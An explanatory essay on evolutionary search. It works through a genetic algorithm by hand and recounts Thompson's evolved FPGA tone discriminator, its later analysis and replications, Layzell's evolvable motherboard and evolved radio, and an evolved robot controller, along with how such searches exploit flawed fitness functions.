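# Unexpected Solutions from Evolutionary Search, and the Trade-off between Capability and Predictability

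## What is evolutionary search, and what counts as an unexpected solution?

Evolutionary search is a way of solving problems by computer through repeated variation and selection. A program generates a batch of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones, alters the copies at random and repeats the process. Engineers have used it to design circuits, lenses, robot gaits and software, and in recent systems a language model makes the alterations. The people who set up a search decide how to represent and score candidates, but they do not specify what the solution should look like, and the results have often surprised them.

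The best-known version of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its candidate solutions are strings of symbols, usually 0s and 1s.

### One generation by hand

A genetic algorithm first needs an encoding. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the example of a robot that has to get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Each move takes two bits (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a 200-bit string holds a whole route. The algorithm also needs a fitness function, which scores each candidate. Here, the closer the robot ends to the exit, the higher the route's score. According to Whitley's tutorial, the encoding and the evaluation are usually the only main parts that depend on the problem.

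The algorithm starts with a population of random strings and scores each one. It then picks pairs of parents at random, favoring strings with higher scores, and can pick the same string more than once. With some probability, it cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the tails, which is called recombination or crossover. It then mutates the offspring by flipping each bit with a small probability. The offspring replace the old population, completing one generation, and the algorithm repeats the process from the scoring step. Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more.

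Four strings of six bits are enough to illustrate evolutionary search. Each string's score is the number of 1s it contains, so the best possible string is 111111. Each string's chance of selection is its share of the total score.

| String | Score | Chance per draw | Drawn when the random number lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100110 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.0–0.3 |
| B: 010000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3–0.4 |
| C: 110101 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4–0.8 |
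| D: 001010 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8–1.0 |

Suppose the four random numbers are 0.52, 0.17, 0.71 and 0.93. The parents selected are then C, A, C and D, so C mates with A and then with D, and B leaves no offspring. Suppose also that the first pair swaps all bits after the third, the second pair swaps all bits after the second, and a single mutation flips the last bit of the third child.

| Parents | Child after crossover | Child after mutation | Score |
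|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 110110 | 110110 | 4 |
| C and A | 100101 | 100101 | 3 |
| C and D | 111010 | 111011 | 5 |
| C and D | 000101 | 000101 | 2 |

The total score has risen from 10 to 14 and the best score from 4 to 5. Crossover can only move 1s between siblings, so it did not change the total. Three of the four extra points came from selection, which used C twice and left out B, and the fourth from the mutation.

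### Programs and chips as candidates

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* describes it as an extension of the genetic algorithm that uses programs instead of fixed-length strings. Programs are usually encoded as trees. In the expression max(x\*x, x+3\*y), "max" is the root and has two branches below it. Crossover replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another. Replacing 3\*y with x−1, for example, gives max(x\*x, x+(x−1)). Candidates can therefore grow or shrink. Unlike the string 110101, they can also act while being scored by the evaluator (the whole apparatus that runs a candidate and computes its score). A program can use up memory or, if nothing prevents it, delete a file.

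Hardware evolution also uses bit strings, but each string describes a physical circuit. The circuit is usually implemented on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose configuration bits determine what its logic cells do and how they connect. In extrinsic evolution, an engineer scores each candidate circuit in a simulation, but *Going back to our roots* points out that the real hardware may not match the simulation. In intrinsic evolution, a computer loads each candidate onto a real chip and measures what it does. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reports the first use of this method on an FPGA, for a circuit that tells two tones apart. Intrinsic evolution avoids the mismatch with simulation, but its measured scores are noisy and can depend on anything that affects the chip, such as temperature.

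### Four properties that come apart

People who call evolved systems unpredictable may mean that the search is random, that nobody could have foreseen the result, that the result fails in use, or that nobody understands it. Any of these can be true without the others.

A process is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. A genetic algorithm on an ordinary computer can be fully deterministic even though it uses "random" numbers, because these come from an arithmetic procedure that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. As López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021) explain in *Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, repeating a run exactly requires the same seed, code and settings, and sometimes the same hardware and software libraries. According to *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017),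 fixing the seed is often enough for a sequential program, but only if the program does not depend on analog inputs. Intrinsic evolution does not meet this condition, because a voltage measured on a chip is an analog input.

A deterministic search can still be very hard to predict. Predictability is how well an observer can say in advance what a search will produce or how its product will behave. If another seed had made the last draw in the four-string example 0.75 instead of 0.93, C would have mated with a copy of itself, and the children would have scored 15 before mutation instead of 13. But D was the only string with a 1 in the third position, so the population would have lost that 1 despite the higher score. Crossover could not have restored it; only a mutation could. The seed fully determines which of these outcomes occurs, but the only evident way to find out is to work through the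 draws, which amounts to running the algorithm.

Realistic searches are far harder to predict. Mitchell describes an experiment by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who evolved strategies for a repeated game as 70-bit strings. There are 2^70 such strings, about 10^21, and the population held twenty. Each random draw changes the material that later draws act on. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) cite a well-known result in computer science that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. This result needs careful application, because a genetic algorithm with a limit on its generations always stops, so anyone with the code and the seed can get the answer by running it. In practice, though, they have no quicker way to get it. López-Ibáñez and colleagues make a similar point about their field. They say the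 behaviour of practical algorithms on non-trivial problems is still too complex to study with mathematics alone, so most of the research relies on experiments.

How predictable a search is depends on what the observer is trying to forecast. Given enough generations and a modest mutation rate, the six-bit search will find 111111 from almost any seed, but its path there will vary. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability by "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance or safety, and accepts that forecasting every step a system takes is often impractical or even undesirable. Its example is six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but differ in how well their successes can be predicted. One system's successes can be predicted fairly well from how winding the road is, and another's from fog. Predicting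 two more requires both variables, and the last two follow no simple pattern, and perhaps none at all.

An evolutionary search can be surprising even when its solutions are not. *Surprise versus unsurprise* (Ronald and Sipper, 2001) gives the example of an evolutionary algorithm that works out how to pack goods. Its running time fluctuates wildly, but every packing it produces is perfectly understandable and usable.

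A product is reliable outside the test if it keeps working in conditions the evaluator never tried. Reliability is different from predictability, since a car that fails in every fog is unreliable but entirely predictable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) draws this distinction when it notes that failure itself can be predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead treats predictability as one of four parts of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and safety. It defines predictability as whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail, which is narrower than whether an outside observer can forecast the failure.

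The last property is explainability after the fact. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, imagine a neural-network face scanner that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer eventually traces the failure to a change in the lighting, but cannot explain it in terms of neurons and connection weights, the level at which the design might be repaired. Even the lighting explanation came only after the scanner had failed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a delivery robot that loses its way to show that explaining a failure afterwards is different from anticipating it. Performance can also be predictable without being fully explained. In their 2001 paper, Ronald and Sipper imagine an evolved cleaning robot that picks up 72% of the litter in tests. Its designer can quote that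 figure to a customer without having a full account of how the robot does it.

### Four kinds of unexpected solution

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand stories of surprise, received 90 and published 32. They grouped the stories by whether the surprise revealed a badly specified fitness function, a bug in software or hardware, a result beyond what the experimenter had hoped for, or a resemblance to living things. For questions of control, sorting solutions by how they got their scores is more useful. This drops the category for resemblance to living things, since a lifelike solution can get its score in any of the ways below, and adds one for physical effects. The examples below are invented.

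- A valid new design: asked for a light shelf bracket, the search returns a lopsided one with a hole where no engineer would put it, and the bracket holds the load.
- A loophole in the fitness function: a route planner scored on average delivery time delivers the nearest parcel and leaves the rest in the van.
- A bug in the simulator or software: a stock-control program orders minus forty crates, and the simulated warehouse pays it for them.
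- An unintended physical effect: an evolved timer circuit keeps time by how fast a neighbouring component warms up.

The route planner and the stock-control program are both exploits, meaning solutions that score well through a flaw in the evaluator or in the medium they run in, without doing the intended task. Their flaws need different fixes. The computer calculated the route planner's average correctly, but the rule was a poor statement of what the company wanted. The warehouse rule may have been fine, but the code allowed an order that no real warehouse would accept.

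Solutions that rely on physical effects can be hard to classify as legitimate or as exploits. The timer does keep time, so it is not an exploit, though it may stop working if somebody moves the component next to it. A "timer" that picked up the signal of a laboratory clock through the wiring would be an exploit, but the two might get identical scores in testing. Lehman and colleagues count Thompson's circuit as a legitimate solution, while noting that it depended on peculiarities of the chip on which it evolved. The circuit did its task, so the fact that it might fail elsewhere is a problem of reliability and doesn't make it an exploit.

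### Unexpected to whom?

All four kinds require an observer who expected something else. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those came from intuition, past experience or theory, and they call it a feature of the experimenter's subjective experience. It can depend heavily on what the observer knows, as one of their stories shows. Carole Knibbe, then a doctoral student, had built a digital model of genome evolution and was disappointed with it. The only clear signal was that genome size varied with the mutation rate, in the non-coding part of the genome as well as the coding part, and Knibbe thought this was trivial. The bioinformatician Laurent Duret, who was better informed, heard about the result in a corridor and was surprised. He called it a scoop because no existing model had predicted the effect for the non-coding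 part.

Ronald and Sipper try to rule out surprise that comes from mere ignorance. In their test, the observer must know all the local rules as the designer wrote them, yet still not find the link between those rules and the system's overall behaviour obvious. They also ask how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to work out that link. By that measure the route planner is a weak case, because the surprise ends as soon as someone looks in the van. The evolved cleaning robot is a stronger one, because it keeps puzzling its designer even while it works.

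Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an event was once it has happened, also distorts the record. It makes many of these stories sound like carelessness, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for it. Their own collection has the opposite bias because it is, in their words, a "greatest hits" selection. It shows that such surprises happen in many laboratories, but not how often they occur per run. They suggest surveying researchers to find that rate.

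Liability law offers a standard that doesn't depend on what the designers had in mind. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the test as whether someone using any available and diligent method could have foreseen the harm. A colleague who read the route planner's scoring rule critically would probably have caught the problem before the first run. It is much harder to name a method that would have alerted anyone to the warm component.

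## How did an evolved chip tell two tones apart without a clock?

In the mid-1990s, Thompson ran the most famous experiment in hardware evolution at the University of Sussex, which he presented in 1996 and published in 1997. He used a genetic algorithm to configure one corner of an FPGA to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip had no clock with which to time the tones, but the search found a working circuit, which Thompson could not explain at first. Popular accounts have since exaggerated how strange and fragile the circuit was.

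### The chip and the task

The chip was a test version of the Xilinx XC6216, an array of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours, computes a simple logical function of two or three of those signals and sends the result to any of the four neighbours. It can also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, with one input and one output in fixed positions, and set the rest of the chip to constant values. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. Thompson could load random strings without checking them because all the chip's internal connections run one way, so no string can damage the chip by joining two outputs.

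The tones were square waves, voltages that switch between high and low. One cycle lasts 1 millisecond at 1 kHz and 0.1 milliseconds at 10 kHz. Ideally, the output would be 5 volts during one tone and 0 volts during the other. This is easy with a clock. Davidson (1997) explains in *Creatures from primordial silicon* that a human designer would count clock ticks between the peaks of the wave and get ten times as many for the lower tone. Thompson also ruled out components outside the chip, such as a resistor and capacitor whose charging time could have served as a timer.

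Without a clock, the chip had only the delays in its own cells to work with, and these were far too short for the job. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Even a signal that passed through all 100 cells in turn would emerge within half a microsecond, and the shorter of the two tones' cycles lasts 200 times as long. In principle, a ring oscillator, a loop of cells in which the signal flips each time it goes round, could act as a clock. But according to Davidson, Thompson thought one unlikely to evolve because it would need far more than 100 cells. Many people thought the task impossible.

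Leaving out the clock also changed what kind of circuit the search could produce. A logic gate is a small transistor amplifier with such high gain that its output normally swings all the way to high or low. Digital designers can treat it as pure logic because they let signals feed back only at controlled moments, usually clock ticks, which gives every gate time to settle. Thompson imposed no such rule, so signals could feed back at any time, and gates could hover or oscillate between the two logic levels.

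### Scoring a circuit

The run started from 50 random strings. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents selected by rank. On average, the top string had twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover happened with a probability of 0.7, and each new string received 2.7 mutations on average.

To score a string, a desktop computer reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency. An integrator, an instrument that adds up a voltage over time, took one reading per tone, which amounted to the average output voltage during that tone. The fitness function then compared the two sets of readings:

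fitness ∝ | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

Here k₁ is 1/30,730.746 and k₂ is 1/30,527.973. The full formula also has a constant factor, which makes no difference when selection depends only on rank.

The two constants correct a measurement error. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is high half the time for either tone, so it should score zero. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, so copying circuits earned a small score when both constants were set to 1. Thompson found that the search could not progress beyond these minor exploits. He measured the effect and chose constants, about 0.7% apart, that gave copying circuits a score of zero.

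Some earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1, so a slightly improved circuit might not score any higher. Scoring the average voltage lets selection favor small improvements long before a circuit can do the task.

Each test took five seconds. Testing 50 strings in each of 5,000 generations required 250,000 tests, or about two weeks of continuous running, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Thompson was busy with another project and reports that the experiment "consumed no human time".

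### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed what the best circuit was doing at each stage.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional drops | Roughly a copy of the input |
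| 1,100 | Almost steady 5 V | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

The best circuit in the first generation did not respond to its input and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. At generation 220, the output rippled just below the normal "high" voltage. This ripple was already a sign of analogue behaviour, because it was faster than the chip can make logic transitions.

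The tidy 1 kHz output of generation 1,100 had gone by generation 1,400, probably because the scoring rule favoured a larger difference between the average voltages for the two tones. An output that stays at 5 volts for one tone and copies the other has averages of 5 and 2.5 volts, a difference of 2.5. Ragged outputs that averaged, say, 4 volts and 1 volt would differ by 3 and so score higher. Thompson comments that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

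By generation 2,800 the two voltages had also swapped, so the higher tone now gave the high output. The fitness function measured only the size of the difference, so the swap did not lower the score. Thompson had allowed either arrangement because he reasoned that solutions are easier to find when there are more of them.

The output had rare spikes until about generation 4,100. Nothing visible changed after that, and Thompson chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed, with no perceptible delay. Davidson reports that further evolution produced a circuit that could tell the spoken word "go" from "stop".

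The population had become genetically similar before its scores began to rise. Thompson notes that this goes against conventional thinking about genetic algorithms. The members of the final population were therefore close relatives, which mattered when Thompson moved the circuit.

### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson next tried to find out which of the 100 cells the circuit needed. He first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, then discarded the cells and wires that were not on any of them. About half remained.

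In the second step, a program clamped a randomly chosen cell (forced its function to give a constant 0 or 1) and measured the fitness again. If fitness fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it kept the clamp on and tried another. These tests were longer than those used during evolution, but they still couldn't detect the effect of clamping certain single cells in the top-left corner. Clamping all of those cells together visibly worsened performance. For these cells, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

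The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet performance suffered when Thompson clamped them. Clamping one in the top-left corner caused occasional unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed, but clamping the one at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. No neighbouring cell used the result of that cell's function, although two active connections ran through it.

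Thompson supposed that the gray cells affected their immediate neighbours physically, since they were not acting through the normal wiring. The paper suggests two possible routes, shared power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling, but does not choose between them.

Later accounts are more definite. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that the circuit used 37 cells, five of them disconnected, and that disabling any one of the five destroyed its ability to tell the tones apart. The article says the most likely cause was magnetic flux, meaning the magnetic fields around the currents in the chip. The count of 37 probably comes from Davidson, who counted 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no logical purpose. Thompson's figure of 32 seems to include the gray cells, since it describes everything the circuit needed. The claim that all five were indispensable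 contradicts Thompson's tests, in which some of the gray cells made only a small difference. Electromagnetic coupling could take the form of magnetic fields, but Thompson never singled them out, and Davidson mentioned a capacitive effect as another possibility.

### Temperature and position on the chip

During evolution, the chip's case temperature was 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At 31.2 °C, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. In between, its output flickered between the two voltages. Both test tones lay well outside this range, so the circuit had a considerable margin for error on frequencies not used during evolution.

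Temperature moved that band. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts in the heat, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts in the cold. Both temperatures were outside the 10-degree range in which the circuit had evolved, and within that range it worked perfectly. Thompson was not surprised by the failures, because without a clock the circuit's only reference for time was the physical behaviour of its components, and properties such as resistance and capacitance change with temperature. Davidson nonetheless calls the narrow range a serious drawback, and gives –20 to 80 °C as typical for a conventional microprocessor.

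The circuit still mostly worked when Thompson moved it to a different part of the chip, although in a common version of the story it worked only on the exact patch of silicon where it evolved. Thompson loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the old position lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population immediately came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the population had a perfect circuit again. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit got worse, but another member performed perfectly.

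So the winning string was tuned to its location, but the members of the population shared a basic design and varied enough that another one suited the new silicon. Keeping only the best string would have discarded that alternative.

Moving the circuit to another region of the same chip is also a milder test than moving it to another chip. When Thompson later tried the circuit on a second XC6216, it again performed worse. Other experimenters had the same problem. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes circuits evolved on real FPGAs to oscillate at chosen frequencies, but their frequencies changed with the temperature and the individual piece of silicon. To fix this, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on several chips at different temperatures.

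### What the later analysis explained

As late as 1997, Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works". He guessed that the feedback loops produced delayed copies of the input, which interfered with the original signal. The chip gave only digital access to its cells, so nobody could check this by measuring the analogue voltages inside.

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later returned to the problem, and their findings did not fit this guess. They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, to see how much that would explain. In this model, the circuit had three parts. Parts A and B contained feedback loops, and part C was a loop that held the output steady. Whenever the input went high, the gates in A and B switched in a cascade that broke all their loops, and both parts settled into fixed states within about 20 nanoseconds.

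They then noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. The circuit did not need a continuous tone. Within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a single pulse, the output went high if the pulse was short and low if it was long. In effect, the circuit measured how long the input had stayed high, which is about 500 microseconds per cycle for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one.

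This was hard to believe, because for almost all of that time nothing in the circuit was changing. Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals out to a pin one at a time. This sometimes upset the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity. Finally, they built a detector out of two spare cells to catch any pulses too brief for their instruments, and it found none.

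An early ancestor of the final circuit gave a better idea of how the timing began. It was the first circuit in the run to respond to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, but the mutations between them had changed details that should not have mattered, such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored.

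Part A of the final circuit behaved in a similar way. When the pulse ended and the loops restarted, the first 100 nanoseconds of A's oscillation varied with the pulse's length. Parts B and C turned that difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this second stage in simulation, and it depended closely on the delays in the connections from A to B and C.

That also explained the role of the gray cells, which was to finely adjust the timing of nearby signals. The cells all lay on or beside those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. This fits Thompson's original finding that clamping them usually did only slight damage, and it makes them much less mysterious than in the popular story. It doesn't establish how a gray cell physically altered a delay.

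Thompson and Layzell could not identify what changed slowly in the chip during the pulse and left part A in a slightly different starting state. The change did not appear in their simulations, and a copy of the circuit built from separate small chips did not work. They ruled out circulating signals, heat produced by the circuit itself and metastability (when a gate hangs for a while between high and low). Their best guess was a stray capacitance, meaning that some part of the chip stored charge without being designed to, and that this charge slowly built up or drained while the input was high.

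An evolved circuit with feedback might run correctly for hours and then change its behaviour permanently, and a five-second test would miss the change. Thompson and Layzell's logic analysis showed that every high half-cycle of the input forced the whole circuit into the same logic state, so it had little chance to drift. They concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely, even though they did not know what the timing element was.

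### Attempts on newer chips

Work of this kind then largely stopped for nearly two decades. Critics had pointed to slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits, but Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, put more weight on the loss of the chip. (This is Derek Whitley, not the author of the genetic-algorithm tutorial.) Xilinx had published what each configuration bit of the XC6200 series did, but it discontinued the series soon after Thompson's experiments, and manufacturers then moved to undocumented and encrypted formats. Experimenters could evolve the bits directly again only after outsiders reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40.

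Whitley and colleagues used 96 cells of an iCE40, again without a clock. Their main result was an oscillator evolved to pulse at a set frequency. It reached the maximum score after about 75 generations, though its frequency was unstable and strayed from the target by up to 100 Hz. They then loaded the same bits onto three other chips of the same model. The circuit produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. On the original chip, heating to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. At 7 °C the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

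For comparison, they had also designed an oscillator by hand, a simple ring of all 96 cells, and run it on four chips. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Chips of the same model clearly differ, but the hand-designed circuit ran on all four. The evolved circuit did much worse, although one circuit tested on three chips is not enough to estimate a failure rate. The ring also supports Thompson's doubts about ring oscillators, since even with 96 cells each cycle lasted only about a tenth of a microsecond, nearly a thousand times shorter than a cycle of the 10 kHz tone.

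In 2021 Whitley and colleagues were still trying to repeat the tone experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) maps Thompson's chip onto an iCE40 and reports evolving a working tone discriminator on it, so the original result was not peculiar to one obsolete chip. The set-up could reconfigure the iCE40 over 130 times as often as earlier approaches could reconfigure their chips.

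In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) gave the search less freedom and harder tasks. They wired 100 cells together at random on a Xilinx Zynq chip and let evolution change only each cell's logical function. The chip can update a cell's function in less than a microsecond, so 10,000 generations of 100 circuits took only several hours.

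One task was to recognise handwritten digits that the team had reduced from 784 pixels to 32 bits. That leaves so little information that even a good conventional neural network gets only about 87% right. Before evolution, the best random circuit reached about 31%, even with a trained classifier to interpret its output. After evolution, the circuits reached almost 60%, and the classifier added little. The same input did not produce exactly the same signal each time, because the circuits were analogue and picked up electronic noise.

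Another task required memory. The circuit received a stream of bits and had to repeat each one three steps later, without memory cells. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues got 100% accuracy in under 250 generations, and attribute the memory to capacitance and signal delays in the hardware. This resembles Thompson and Layzell's guess about the tone circuit, but the timescales are very different. Each bit lasted 0.16 microseconds, so the circuit had to hold it for about half a microsecond, which ordinary delays across 100 cells could provide. Thompson's circuit had to register a pulse a thousand times longer.

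## In what other physical systems has search used effects nobody intended?

The tone circuit was hard to explain partly because nobody could attach a probe inside the chip. Paul Layzell, who worked with Thompson on the later analysis, built a circuit board that avoided this problem and used it to evolve simple transistor circuits. Some of them depended on the lab's oscilloscope, a soldering iron on a nearby bench or, apparently, radio signals from the computers in the room. Searches in other physical systems have found equally unplanned solutions, including one in a fusion reactor that alarmed the physicists who ran it.

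### The evolvable motherboard

*The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a grid of about 1,500 electronic switches that can join plug-in components in any combination, which allows about 10^420 different circuits. A genetic algorithm sets the switches, and a researcher can then measure the voltage at any connection. Each closed switch has a resistance of about 50 ohms and a little capacitance, so it can become a working part of the circuit as well as a connection.

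Layzell's first task was a NOT gate, which gives a low output for a high input and a high output for a low one. The fitness function was the total output voltage for 50 low inputs minus the total for 50 high inputs. In one run, Layzell included a poor hand-made gate in the first population. Its score tripled over about 470 generations, mainly because the search connected the transistor to ground through all five spare paths at once. Using several paths lowered the resistance, so switches meant only to make connections served as a resistor of a useful size.

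Another run, started from random strings, made no progress for about 2,000 generations, then produced a nearly perfect gate within another 50. The circuit did not use the ground connection, and according to the circuit diagram it should not have worked. Layzell found that its current was reaching ground through the oscilloscope displaying its output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. In a later simulation, the circuit worked with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope, so an ordinary 10-megohm resistor would presumably have worked on the board too.

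The gate failed without a measuring instrument that nobody had thought of as part of the circuit, but it was otherwise quite portable. Layzell swapped its transistors for others of the same type, a change that often disrupts evolved hardware, and got almost identical scores.

A third run, with ten transistors available, produced a gate that did not need the oscilloscope. It used eight of them, and removing any one of the eight broke it. But whichever transistor Layzell removed, some other member of the final population still scored more than 75% of the maximum. Thompson had seen something similar when he moved his population to a new part of the chip.

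### The evolved radio

Layzell then tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Like the tone circuit, it had to work without the resistor and capacitor that usually set the timing, because large capacitors are hard to build into a chip.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), explain that a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. Layzell therefore gave credit for any output signal, even noise, so that selection would have something to work on:

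fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. Layzell counted this term only above 60 Hz, so that a circuit could not raise its score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply.

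Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with frequencies within 1% of the target. Some circuits, however, scored well but showed no stable oscillation on an oscilloscope. Their outputs were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. Each test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the signals seem to have been steady enough over that time to score well.

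A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the board served as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 megohms, provided the input. The researchers tested the input by bringing a hand close to the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high while the hand was near, but fell if the person was earthed. This is good evidence that the circuits responded to electric fields in the room. The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is less direct, because Bird and Layzell do not report switching the PCs off.

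Judged as an oscillator, the "radio" was an exploit, since it generated no signal of its own and would presumably have lost its score in a room without computers. Bird and Layzell still valued it because the search had built a sensor for something no experimenter had specified. They argue that this is practically impossible in simulation, because the programmer has to specify in advance which outside influences can affect which parts. A programmer simulating a ten-transistor oscillator would not think to include interference from the PC on the next desk.

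Layzell's ten successful oscillators also depended on their particular components and surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron from the mains, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and filters. Reloading the circuit made it work again with the iron either on or off. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, perhaps because the original order left behind some charge that the circuit needed to start.

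Nobody fully explained these oscillators. The motherboard let researchers probe the connections to each switch but not the circuitry inside it, and the switches almost certainly played an important part. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find did not oscillate.

### A robot controller with 32 bits of memory

The radio and the oscilloscope were accidents, but in an experiment before the tone circuit, Thompson had deliberately given a search control over a physical property that designers normally suppress. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) describes the circuit, which steered a two-wheeled robot away from the walls of a room, and calls it the first evolved hardware controller for a real robot.

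The robot, "Mr Chips", was 63 cm tall and had two sonars, one pointing left and one right. Five times a second, each sonar sent out a sound and held its output high until the first echo came back, so a more distant wall gave a longer pulse. A conventional design would use timers to turn the pulses into numbers, a central controller to compute a speed for each wheel, and more circuitry to turn the speeds into pulses for the motors. Thompson kept only the controller and connected the sonars and motors directly to it.

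That stage was a small look-up table in a memory chip. Its inputs were the two sonar signals and two signals fed back from its own outputs. For each of the 16 possible input combinations, the table stored one bit for each of its two outputs, or 32 bits in all. In a normal controller, a clock controls when every signal passes through. In this one, the genetic algorithm set the clock's speed, from about 2 Hz to several thousand, and determined whether each signal was clocked or passed straight through. Thompson and colleagues say that software could not simulate the evolved circuit, because its behaviour depended on exactly when unclocked signals changed relative to clocked ones.

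The fitness function rewarded the robot for staying near the centre of the room and penalised it for standing still. Each candidate had four trials from different starting positions, and only its worst score counted. During evolution the real circuit drove the real motors, but the wheels spun in the air. A computer calculated where the robot would have gone and sent back artificial echoes with realistic noise.

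After 35 generations the robot avoided walls very well, both in this virtual room and in a real one measuring 2.9 by 4.2 metres. When it started repeatedly from the same place in the real room, it behaved in the same general way, but its path varied each time, occasionally by a lot. The robot therefore avoided walls predictably, although its exact path was hard to forecast.

One of the evolved controllers had a clock that ticked only nine times a second, about twice the sonar rate. The sonar signals were not synchronised to the clock, but the motor outputs could change only when it ticked. What the motors did therefore depended partly on chance, because an echo pulse might or might not be present at a tick. A longer pulse is more likely to overlap a tick, so the distance to a wall could change the odds of a motor switching on without any component measuring that distance. Thompson and colleagues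 could check that their diagram of the circuit was consistent with the robot's behaviour, but they say it would have been very difficult to predict the behaviour from the diagram.

They also tested whether the freedom over timing mattered. All three runs in which every signal had to wait for the clock failed. The three runs in which no signal waited for the clock each produced a recognisable wall-avoider, but a much worse one than the search had found when it controlled the timing. Six runs are a small sample, but they suggest that the search did best when it could mix clocked and unclocked signals.

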